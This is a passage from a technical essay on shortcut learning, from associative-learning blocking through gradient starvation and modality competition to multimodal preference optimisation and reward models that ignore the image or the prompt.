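| 3 | 0.744 | 0.248 | 0.008 |
| Limit | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |

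The strong cue gains three times as much as the weak cue at every step, so the final split is 75 to 25. The weak cue stops at 0.25, even though it predicts the outcome perfectly, because no error is left to learn from.

In blocking, the strong cue has already reached 1 by itself, so the error is zero from the first combined trial and the new cue gains nothing, no matter how long training continues. If the strong cue has only reached 0.8, the two cues share the remaining 0.2 and end at 0.95 and 0.05. This matches the partial blocking in the rats that had four noise trials.

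Because predictions add up, two cues that an animal has learned separately, each to a strength of 1, give a combined prediction of 2 when they appear together. The error is then −1, so both cues lose strength even though the outcome still arrives. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment by Rescorla that found this decline.

The rule is a simplification, and animals do not always follow it. Sosa and Treviño describe evidence of overshadowing after a single trial, when the rule gives neither cue any strength to compete with. In other studies, an overshadowed cue regained its effect after the experimenters weakened the stronger one, which suggests that the animals had learned about it without showing it. Kamin's blocked cue did not recover in this way. Blocking is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. The review *Selectivity in associative learning*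 describes it as replicated many times, but Maes and colleagues later reported 15 failures to reproduce it. Soto replied that existing learning theories could account for most of the failures. In some experiments, responses may have been too weak to show a difference, and in some the animals perceived both cues through the same sense. Soto also argued that rodents find tones more salient than lights, which made it difficult for tones to block lights in some of the experiments.

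### The same rule in a linear model

The same rule applies to a simple machine-learning model. The right answer is $s$, either +1 or −1, and the model receives two features that each determine $s$ exactly, $x_A = a s$ and $x_B = b s$, where $a$ and $b$ are the features' scales. The model's output is $w_A x_A + w_B x_B$. Training uses gradient descent, which changes the two weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest.

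The contribution of feature A to the output is $c_A = a w_A$, and that of B is $c_B = b w_B$. The output is right when they add up to 1. Writing $e = 1 - c_A - c_B$ for the error and $\eta$ for the learning rate, one step gives

$$\Delta w_A = \eta\, a\, e, \qquad \Delta c_A = a\,\Delta w_A = \eta\, a^2 e, \qquad \Delta c_B = \eta\, b^2 e.$$

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with saliences $a^2$ and $b^2$. Scale matters twice because a larger feature makes its weight grow faster and also multiplies that weight in the output. If both weights start at zero, the contributions stay in the ratio $a^2$ to $b^2$. A feature three times as large as the other therefore contributes nine times as much, 90 per cent against 10, although the two are equally accurate.

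The outcome changes if the features are noisy. Suppose the model sees $a(s+\varepsilon_A)$ and $b(s+\varepsilon_B)$, where $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are independent random errors with variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$. The average squared error is now

$$(1-c_A-c_B)^2 + \sigma_A^2 c_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 c_B^2,$$

which has a single minimum, at $c_A : c_B = 1/\sigma_A^2 : 1/\sigma_B^2$. The scales have dropped out. A linear model that trains for long enough reaches this best weighting whichever feature is larger.

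Training may take a long time to reach the best weighting. Suppose channel A is three times as large as channel B but noisier, with noise variances of 1 for A and 0.25 for B. The best weighting gives A a contribution of 1/6 and B a contribution of 2/3, but early in training A's contribution grows nine times as fast as B's. With small steps, A's contribution climbs to about 0.44 while B's is still about 0.12, then falls as B's continues to grow. If training stopped at A's peak, the model would depend mostly on the worse channel.

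### Availability against predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) independently varied the two properties contrasted in this example, predictivity and availability. They generated artificial data from a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Each is a random number that tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, and its predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that its sign matches the class. They fixed $\rho_c$ at 0.9 and kept $\rho_s$ at or below that. They multiplied each feature by an amplification factor, $\alpha_s$ or $\alpha_c$, and added both into one list of 100 numbers. The network had to predict the class from this list.

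A good classifier ought to use both features to some extent, so relying on the shortcut is not in itself an error. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They tested both on a regular grid of $n$ feature combinations and calculated

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right),$$

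where $\hat y_i$ is 1 if the classifier chooses the positive class and 0 otherwise. A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores 1, and one that uses only the core feature scores −1. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. If the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This happened, for example, when the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Adding layers in that setting increased the bias. When the features were equally predictive, networks with nonlinear units, which can respond to combinations and thresholds, were more biased than linear ones. A single nonlinear layer was enough to produce a clear bias.

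The same effect appeared in pictures. Hermann and colleagues represented the two features as the colours of a circle and a square, and varied how available each feature was by changing the size of its shape. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, tended to rely on the larger shape's colour even when it was less predictive of the class. On photographs of birds, the network relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on pictures where the bird and background indicated different classes.

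In their mathematical analysis of the nonlinear case, a wide network with one layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. Here $a_i$ is feature $i$'s amplification, and $\mu_i$ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which grows with its predictivity. Predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 correspond to $\mu$ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the network would be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification was more than about 1.24 times the other's. The proof assumes little variation within each class and replaces part of the network's formula with an approximation. The difference in sensitivity also appears only in a ninth derivative, so the result indicates the direction of the bias but hardly its size.

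Linear networks show no availability bias in the same analysis. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) question the assumption of little variation and show that linear networks can still favour the shortcut when it fits most of the training examples. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel splits what the network must learn into independent patterns. With squared error, the part of pattern $i$ still unlearned after time $t$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, so the network learns patterns with a large $\lambda_i$ first. In their clustered data, patterns from large clusters have a large $\lambda_i$.

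The imbalance can persist after training has finished. If the clusters' centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on cluster $k$'s direction has size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take a shortcut cluster with 95 per cent of the examples and another with 5 per cent. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. If it is 0.5, they are 0.66 and 0.09. This does not contradict the earlier calculation for noisy features. The linear network does reach the best fit to its training data, but if the shortcut works for 95 per cent of them, the best fit leans on the shortcut. More training cannot correct that, whereas it can correct a preference that comes only from one feature being faster to learn.

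### Competition between jointly trained channels

The features in these experiments share one input, but a multimodal network usually has a separate part for each kind of input, or modality, and these parts can learn at different speeds. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed the greedy learner hypothesis, which is that a network trained on several modalities comes to rely on the one it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the others.

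Their networks had one branch per modality, with connections through which the branches exchanged information. To measure what a branch gained from the exchange, they replaced the other branch's signal with its average over the training data. If $A(f_0)$ is the accuracy of branch 0 with the exchange and $A(f_0')$ is its accuracy without it, the conditional utilization rate of modality 1 given modality 0 is

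$$u(m_1\mid m_0) = \frac{A(f_0)-A(f_0')}{A(f_0)}.$$

One network that learned to recognise hand gestures from colour and depth video relied almost entirely on depth. Its colour branch lost 63 per cent of its accuracy when it no longer received depth information, while its depth branch lost 1 per cent without colour.

Depth might simply be the more informative modality, so Wu and colleagues also trained networks on two identical copies of one input. Over many runs with different starting weights, the difference between the two utilization rates was symmetric around zero, so neither copy was systematically favoured. With different modalities, the difference averaged about 0.4 for gestures and 0.3 for coloured digits, but only 0.1 for front and rear views of objects. Networks trained on each view alone scored 89 and 88 per cent, so the two views are almost equally informative. The larger imbalances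 may therefore partly reflect differences in how informative the modalities are, as well as in how quickly networks learn from them.

Intervening on the speed gives stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues added training steps that speeded up learning from whichever modality was lagging.

| Test accuracy (%) | Best single modality | Both, ordinary training | Both, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured and grey digits | 99.14 | 45.26 | 91.01 |
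| Front and rear views | 89.34 | 90.09 | 91.37 |
| Gestures, from scratch | 77.59 | 79.81 | 80.22 |
| Gestures, pretrained | 78.98 | 83.20 | 83.82 |

The digits are the extreme case because their colour matched the digit in training but mostly stopped doing so in the evaluation. Ordinary training on both the coloured and grey images reached less than half the accuracy available from the grey images alone. On the other tasks, the two-modality network beat the best single-modality one even without rebalancing. On the gesture task, the gains from rebalancing were within the variation between runs. Greedy learning does serious damage when the favoured channel stops being reliable, but it may do little harm otherwise.

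#### Modality competition

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for a simplified network. Each modality has its own one-layer encoder, the network adds the encoders' outputs, and a fixed final layer turns the sum into a choice among $K$ classes. Each modality's data consist of a few active features plus noise, and occasionally one modality contains too little information to identify the class. The weights start at small random values, and the units use a smoothed ReLU that responds very weakly to small inputs.

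Training such a network brings its training error to zero, but with some probability a given modality's encoder learns poor features. The decisive phase comes at the start. Let $\Gamma$ measure how well an encoder's best unit matches the feature for a class. Early in training it grows roughly as

$$\Gamma_{t+1} \approx \Gamma_t + \eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3,$$

where $A$ depends on the strength of the signal. With $q=3$, growth is proportional to the square of the current value, so a small lead widens quickly. If one modality starts at 0.011 and the other at 0.010, with equal signals and small steps, the second has only reached about 0.1 when the first reaches 1. By then the first modality is classifying the examples correctly, the loss falls, and the second has little left to learn from.

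The winning modality can differ from class to class, so a network could use the photo for buses and the caption for dogs, as in the mixed policies that earn the same reward. A stronger signal makes a modality more likely to win, but the weaker one always has some chance because the starting weights are random. Huang and colleagues prove only that the losing encoder's error is at least $1/K$, or 1 per cent with 100 classes. This is much weaker than their description of its performance as almost random guessing, which would be wrong 99 per cent of the time.

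#### Gradient starvation

How much the network learns from the slower feature also depends on the loss. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which for two classes is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The margin $m$ is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. Each example's gradient is scaled by $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once a fast feature has brought an example to a margin of 4, the gradient from that example for learning any other feature is about 1/28 of what it was at a margin of zero.

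This is gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. If $s_1$ is the strength of one feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to another, the first starves the second when

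$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening the first feature leaves the network responding less to the second. They proved that this happens for two slightly coupled features of unequal strength. The proof applies to very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights, with two classes and a penalty on large weights.

In one demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved clusters of points. When the clusters overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a small shift left a narrow gap between them, the network separated them by the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

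Starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features may keep the network from fitting noise if the dominant feature remains reliable after training. Hermann and colleagues add that "strength" in this theory combines a feature's predictivity with its availability, or how easy it is to use, so it cannot show which of the two made the network rely on that feature.

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a penalty on large outputs, which stops a quickly learned feature from continuing to increase the margin. Lim and colleagues show that this does not always help. As the penalty becomes very strong, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one it would learn with squared error, and that boundary already favours the shortcut when most examples contain it. Starvation is therefore one of several causes of shortcut learning. Goyal, Baek and colleagues use a related argument about gradients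 to explain why instruction tuning can make a model rely less on supplied text.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In supervised learning, every example shows the right answer, and the gradient reaches all the features that could help produce it. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from answers it has produced. If the model rarely uses a strategy, it gets little practice at that strategy and rarely earns reward with it.

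Consider a policy that chooses strategy A, reading the text, with probability $p$, and strategy B, reading the image, otherwise. Let $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so that $\theta$ is the preference for A, and let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the strategies' current success rates. The expected reward is $J = p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$. Since $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$, the policy gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B).$$

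If both strategies succeed equally often, the average update is zero, although chance differences between samples can still shift the preference. Otherwise, the preference moves on average towards the strategy that currently succeeds more often, regardless of how good the other could become with practice. GRPO changes the size of the updates by comparing answers within a group, but with rewards of 0 and 1 the average update still favours the currently more successful strategy.

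The following numbers are made up for illustration. Reading the text succeeds 60 per cent of the time and never improves. Reading the image succeeds 30 per cent of the time until the model has tried it 1,000 times, and 90 per cent from then on. Each training step uses 100 answers, and $\theta$ changes by the gradient above, with a learning rate of 1.

| | Starts with text 50% of the time | Starts with text 90% of the time |
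|---|---|---|
| Step at which image attempts reach 1,000 | about 42 | about 532 |
| Share of answers using text at that step | 89% | 99.4% |
| Share of answers using text at step 200 | 3% | 98% |

Both models first shift towards the text, because text works better at first. The model that starts at 50 per cent still uses the image often enough to become good at it, and the gradient then starts to favour the image. The other model has used the image only about 690 times by step 200. If training ends there, that model is about 60 per cent accurate and relies on the text, although the same reward would have favoured the image after more practice.

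The gradient never brings $p$ to exactly 1, so in this illustration the second model would eventually switch too. But real runs have a fixed length, and a strategy that appears in one answer out of several hundred may be absent from most groups. If the second model had stayed at 90 per cent text, it would have made ten image attempts per step and reached 1,000 by step 100. A penalty for moving away from the reference model can therefore keep the model practising a neglected strategy, although it also preserves its preference for the text.

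In a counterpart to starvation, a channel that earns reward early uses up the signal that might have trained another. Once the captions in Ye and colleagues' experiment made nearly every answer right, few GRPO groups still contained the mix of right and wrong answers that training needs. Xu has measured when a broadly similar shortcut sets in during training on video.

### From small networks to pretrained models

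Most of this theory starts with small random weights or none, and most of the experiments use small supervised classifiers. Some of the findings also hold after pretraining. Hermann and colleagues found that backgrounds influence networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on birds and on faces, and found that the shortcut labels were closer than the correct labels to the patterns that the network's kernel learns fastest.

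These networks are still image classifiers, and some of the results depend more than others on the random starting weights. In Huang and colleagues' proof, chance differences in those weights decide which modality the network comes to rely on. They note that pretraining can give every modality good features, which would remove much of the effect of chance. The proofs about kernels assume very wide or linear networks, and none of the theorems here covers reinforcement learning on a pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind current language models.

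A pretrained vision-language model is more like Kamin's rats after their noise trials than like a new network, because it often already has a text strategy that works, as Qwen2.5-VL's scores on MathVerse without the pictures showed. In the linear model, a text feature that starts with a contribution of 0.8 leaves only 0.2 for the two features to share, whatever their scales. How available a feature is then depends on what the model learned earlier, so the model won't necessarily rely on the simplest feature in the data. By the same reasoning, a model with strong visual skills and little use for captions would rely more on images.

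Ye and colleagues' caption experiment gives some idea of how strong the competition is in such a model. Models trained with captions improved at reading drawings a little over a third as much as models trained without them. Complete blocking would have meant no improvement, so the blocking was substantial but partial.

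## Preference training that ignores the image or the prompt

Preference data for a vision-language model usually consist of an image $m$, a question $q$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. With the prompt split into image and question, the DPO loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid m,q)}\right).$$

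Both terms contain the same image, so a model can reduce this loss without learning anything about images. Suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor $e^{g(q,y)}$ that depends only on the text:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)\,e^{g(q,y)}}{N(m,q)}$$

Here $N(m,q)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends on the image but is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

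$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(q,y_w)-g(q,y_l)\,]\big)$$

Before training, $g$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.13 when $g(q,y_w)$ exceeds $g(q,y_l)$ by 20, whatever the image shows. The model might reach that difference by learning that short, cautious answers are usually preferred to long, detailed ones.

Such a model's answers still vary from image to image, because the reference model's probabilities depend on the image. But everything the model learned from the preference data applies equally to any image. The loss would penalise this only if the same two answers also appeared with another image and the opposite label, which hardly ever happens by chance with free-form answers. The argument also applies to a retrieved document or a tool result, since both answers in a pair share those too.

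### The image preference in mDPO

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, called this problem unconditional preference. To test for it, they trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference examples, once with the images and once without. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers about pictures on a scale of zero to six, the model trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. But ordinary DPO had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement that the images could have contributed to. More preference data did not help ordinary DPO either.

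Their method, mDPO, adds a second comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. Let $m_w$ be the true image and $m_l$ a corrupted one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\right)$$

This loss stays at 0.69 if training raises the answer's probability by the same factor under both images, and it falls only if the factors differ. Some reinforcement learning methods use a related comparison with a masked image.

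The new loss can also fall if the answer becomes less likely under both images, as long as it drops further under the corrupted one. Ordinary DPO has a similar weakness, and Wang and colleagues found that it often made the preferred answer less likely. They therefore added an anchor,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)} - \delta\right),$$

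with $\delta$ set to zero, which pushes the preferred answer's probability above its level in the reference model. mDPO minimises the sum of the three losses. In the table, AMBER coverage is the share of the objects in a picture that the model mentions.

| Model | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench answers with hallucinations (%) | Object HalBench responses with invented objects (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
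|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, 3 billion parameters | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 75.6 |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 74.1 |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, 7 billion parameters | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 52.4 |

Bunny mentioned fewer real objects after mDPO, so it may have invented fewer objects partly because it described less. That explanation doesn't fit LLaVA, whose coverage of real objects stayed slightly above its starting level. The image comparison contributed more than the anchor, since removing it lowered Bunny's MMHalBench score to 2.36, while removing the anchor lowered the score to 2.50.

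The improvement was uneven across question types. On adversarial questions, which assume something false about the picture, Bunny's score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. That category, one of eight, accounts for about half of the total gain. On questions about objects' attributes, the score fell from 3.92 before preference training to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO. A model may reject a false premise because it has checked the picture or because it has become more willing to contradict the user, and the benchmark score does not distinguish between the two.

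### Detailed looking or detecting corruption

mDPO corrupts an image by randomly cropping it to less than 20 per cent of the original. A model may be able to recognise such a crop without working out what it shows. Suppose it raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by $a$ when the image looks whole and lowers it by $a$ when the image looks cropped. The margin in the image loss is then $2\beta a$, so the loss approaches zero as $a$ grows, whether or not the answer is true of the image. The anchor loss also falls, and the model can reduce the ordinary DPO loss by learning a preference based only on the text. All three losses can therefore fall without the model checking the answer against the image.

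Models could do this in principle, but Wang and colleagues' comparison of different rejected images gives some evidence that they don't rely on it entirely. With a random photo as the rejected image, Bunny reached 2.81 on MMHalBench but still invented objects in 40.7 per cent of its Object HalBench responses, about as many as with no image comparison. With the small crops, that figure was 27.0 per cent. A random photo is easy to spot because it usually has the wrong subject, whereas a crop keeps part of the right scene, and the model seems to have learned more from this harder comparison.

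Later results are less favourable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models with several methods on about 5,000 examples. They tested the models on MMHalBench and on MMVP, which pairs images that differ in visible details but get similar encodings from CLIP, a common image encoder. The table gives the MMHalBench hallucination rate, then MMVP accuracy, both in per cent.

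| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 / 60.7 | 18.1 / 77.7 | 22.3 / 70.6 |
| DPO | 37.5 / 62.7 | 11.5 / 78.0 | 18.8 / 71.3 |
| mDPO | 49.8 / 58.3 | 14.9 / 76.3 | 21.3 / 69.3 |
| Three random photos | 36.5 / 60.3 | 16.7 / 78.3 | 16.7 / 74.3 |
| MISP-DPO (three selected photos) | 32.3 / 63.0 | 11.5 / 79.0 | 13.5 / 72.0 |

mDPO reduced hallucinations in all three models, yet all three got worse at telling similar pictures apart. Ordinary DPO did better on both measures. The drops on MMVP amount to only a few questions each, and this version of mDPO used an image generated by a diffusion model instead of a crop, so the experiment is not an exact repetition of the original. Still, it suggests that a model can hallucinate less without seeing more detail, and that hallucination benchmarks alone are weak evidence for better looking.

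#### Several wrong images

MISP-DPO, the method that Li, Wang and colleagues propose, compares the true image with three others at once. If $a_i$ is the answer's implicit reward under wrong image $i$ minus its reward under the true image, the image loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1+\sum_i e^{a_i}\Big).$$

This loss stays high if the model fails to distinguish even one wrong image from the true one. With values of −5, −5 and 0, it is about 0.70, compared with 0.02 if all three are −5. The wrong images are ordinary photos, so detecting corruption would not help the model lower the loss. The selection method favours photos that differ from the true one in varied ways, such as the objects they contain or their layout.

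MISP-DPO had the lowest or joint lowest hallucination rate for every model and raised each model's MMVP score. But three random photos gave the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model a higher MMVP score than three selected ones, so it isn't clear that the selection improved fine-grained vision. Using five photos instead of three reduced accuracy on another benchmark, HallusionBench.

#### Balancing the channels

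Other methods change the rejected answers. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (2025) produces them by masking either the image or the text. If a picture of a polar bear is masked, for example, the model may say the bear is brown because most bears are. Training then steers the model away from answers it would give using only one channel. Such an answer may still be right, which would make the training pair misleading, so the method gives less weight to pairs that look unreliable.

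But here too, both answers in a pair share one image, so a model could reduce the loss by learning to avoid the most typical answer. It might then call brown bears white. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) looks for especially difficult negatives and reports gains on general vision-language tasks and hallucination benchmarks.

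Ordinary DPO can strengthen a model's use of images when the preferred answers contain facts found only in the images. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read long texts as pictures of pages. The researchers had a model answer from the text itself and from the pictures, then trained it to prefer the text-based answer when given the pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B's score for finding facts planted in the pages rose from 74.5 to 83.0. Some of the gain may come from better-formed answers, but a preference based only on the question could not supply facts the model had never read.

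#### Pairs in which each image has its own answer

A stronger remedy gives the second image a correct answer too. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, pair an image $m$ with a similar one, $m'$. For the same question, the model should prefer $y$ over $y'$ when it sees $m$, and $y'$ over $y$ when it sees $m'$. If it has only a text preference with margin $\Delta$ for $y$, the margins for the two images are $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$, and the combined loss is

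$$-\log\sigma(\Delta)-\log\sigma(-\Delta) = \log\big(2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}\big) \ge \log 4.$$

The loss is lowest at $\Delta = 0$, where training starts, so a text preference can only increase it. A blind model fails on counterfactual pairs for the same reason.

Liu and colleagues also object to the derivation of the image loss in mDPO. In the theory behind DPO, an answer's reward is its implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(m,q)$, where $Z$ is a normalising sum over all possible answers. This extra term cancels when both answers share an image. When the images differ, it leaves

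$$\beta\log\frac{Z(m_w,q)}{Z(m_l,q)},$$

which mDPO's loss omits. The symmetric loss compares two answers under one image at a time and avoids the problem. The omission does not stop mDPO's loss from training a model to distinguish images, and Wang and colleagues' comparison of crops with random photos shows that the choice of images matters a good deal even when the loss stays the same.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* that similar photos are still too easy to tell apart, because they differ in style and background as well as in the relevant fact. They used an image-editing model to change one detail and leave the rest nearly unchanged, and rewrote the answer to match. Of their 19,453 pairs, 10,632 change an attribute, 7,993 change whether something is present and only 828 change a relation between objects. The model sees both versions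 in one prompt and has to answer about the first or the second, in random order.

Their method had the best overall results on five benchmarks, and the edited images also improved other preference methods. But editing can leave traces, and a model might learn to match pictures that look edited with answers that look rewritten. Small, clean edits reduce this risk but don't remove it.

### Reward models that skip the image

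Reward models often learn from the same kind of data. If $r(m,q,y)$ is the score for an answer, the usual loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w)-r(m,q,y_l)\big)$. Both answers again share the image, so a score based only on the text can achieve a low loss.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models based on InternVL2-8B on three preference datasets and tested each model on all three. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged the answers. In POVID, the rejected answers are correct answers with false details inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in models' answers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model ranked the preferred answer higher.

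| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averaged 91.4 per cent on the dataset used in training and 68.1 per cent on the others. The reward model that scored perfectly on POVID did slightly worse than chance on RLHF-V. The amount of data was not the main reason, since a VLFeedback model trained on 3,000 instructions instead of 79,000 did almost as well on the other datasets.

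Removing the images in training, testing or both reduced reward models' accuracy on the familiar dataset by only 1.2 to 2.8 points on average. The models partly rely on answer length as a shortcut, as the preferred answer is longer in 67.8 per cent of RLHF-V's pairs but only 31.5 per cent of POVID's. Yet text-only reward models remained accurate on test sets balanced for length. In POVID, the inserted errors often add descriptions unrelated to the question, and a reward model can learn to penalize these without using the image.

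To measure how much a full reward model depends on such patterns, Li, Wen and colleagues train a text-only model on the same data. They use it to divide the pairs in an unfamiliar dataset into those it ranks correctly and those it gets wrong. The shortcut-failure degradation is the difference in the full model's accuracy:

$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}(\text{text-only model right}) - \text{Acc}(\text{text-only model wrong})$$

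The difference ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. This probably overstates the reliance on text, because both models would get ambiguous or mislabelled pairs wrong even if the full model used the image. But such a large difference, combined with the small drop in performance when the images were removed, is hard to explain without a text shortcut.

#### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

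The remedy trains a full reward model and a text-only one side by side. If their losses on a pair are $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{L}_t$, the full model's loss on that pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L}+\mathcal{L}_t}.$$

If the full model's loss on a pair is 0.3, the pair's weight is 0.8 when the text-only loss is 1.2 and 0.25 when the text-only loss is 0.1. Training therefore focuses on pairs that can't be judged from the text alone. The finished system uses only the full model.

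In *The Devil Is in the Details*, this raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent and lowered it by 1.2 points on familiar ones. Versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points. Dividing the image into more parts, which exposes finer details, had less effect. It generally helped a little, but going from six parts to twelve hardly reduced the shortcut-failure degradation.

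The method depends on some pairs that the text-only model gets wrong. POVID has few such pairs, since a text-only model ranks 98.8 per cent of its test pairs correctly. The weighting still helped on POVID, perhaps because the text-only model makes more mistakes early in training.

### Reward models that skip the prompt

A reward model for text scores a response to a prompt, but it can likewise ignore the prompt, because properties of the responses alone, such as length, often predict which one people preferred. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, took response pairs from two datasets used to train a strong reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, and replaced their prompts with unrelated ones. The difference in score between the two responses stayed close to its original value.

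They split the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

The prompt-free reward $r_2$ is the same whatever the prompt, and the prompt-related reward $r_1$ depends on both. For two responses, let $\Delta r$ be the difference in their total rewards. The difference in their prompt-free rewards, $\Delta r_2$, is the value that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x)-\Delta r_2)\big] = \tfrac12,$$

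where the average covers different prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have led to these responses. Once the prompt-free part is gone, the remaining preference is neutral on average. For example, if $\Delta r$ is 3 for one prompt and 1 for another equally likely one, $\Delta r_2$ is 2. The prompt-related differences are then 1 and −1. The reward model chooses the same response both times, but the second prompt actually counts against it.

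During training, Mao and colleagues update the reward model on pairs in which the preferred response's prompt-free score is lower than the other response's, or only slightly higher. They put the remaining pairs back for later. They tested this on data in which the longer response was preferred 80 per cent of the time. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 50.6 to 55.8 per cent.

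Another test added copies of training examples with the preferences reversed. Each copied prompt also asked for a very long or very short response, so that the reversed preference was correct. A reward model that reads prompts should handle both versions. With the copies added, ordinary training scored 46.4 per cent on RewardBench, down from 52.0 without them, and the new method scored 51.6. The new method avoided most of the harm largely by concentrating on the original examples, so this is not strong evidence that the reward model learned to follow the added instruction. On ordinary preference data, the method raised RewardBench accuracy from 72 to 82 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66 to 75 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

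*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) has a similar aim. It separates the intention behind a prompt from the context-free properties of a response, and trains the reward model to favour responses that fit the intention.

#### Removing the question and replacing it

Reward models for mathematics can work without the question and still use it when it is present. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models choose the best of several solutions to each problem, then removed the question from the input or replaced it with one from another problem. The figures are average accuracies over four mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

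| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
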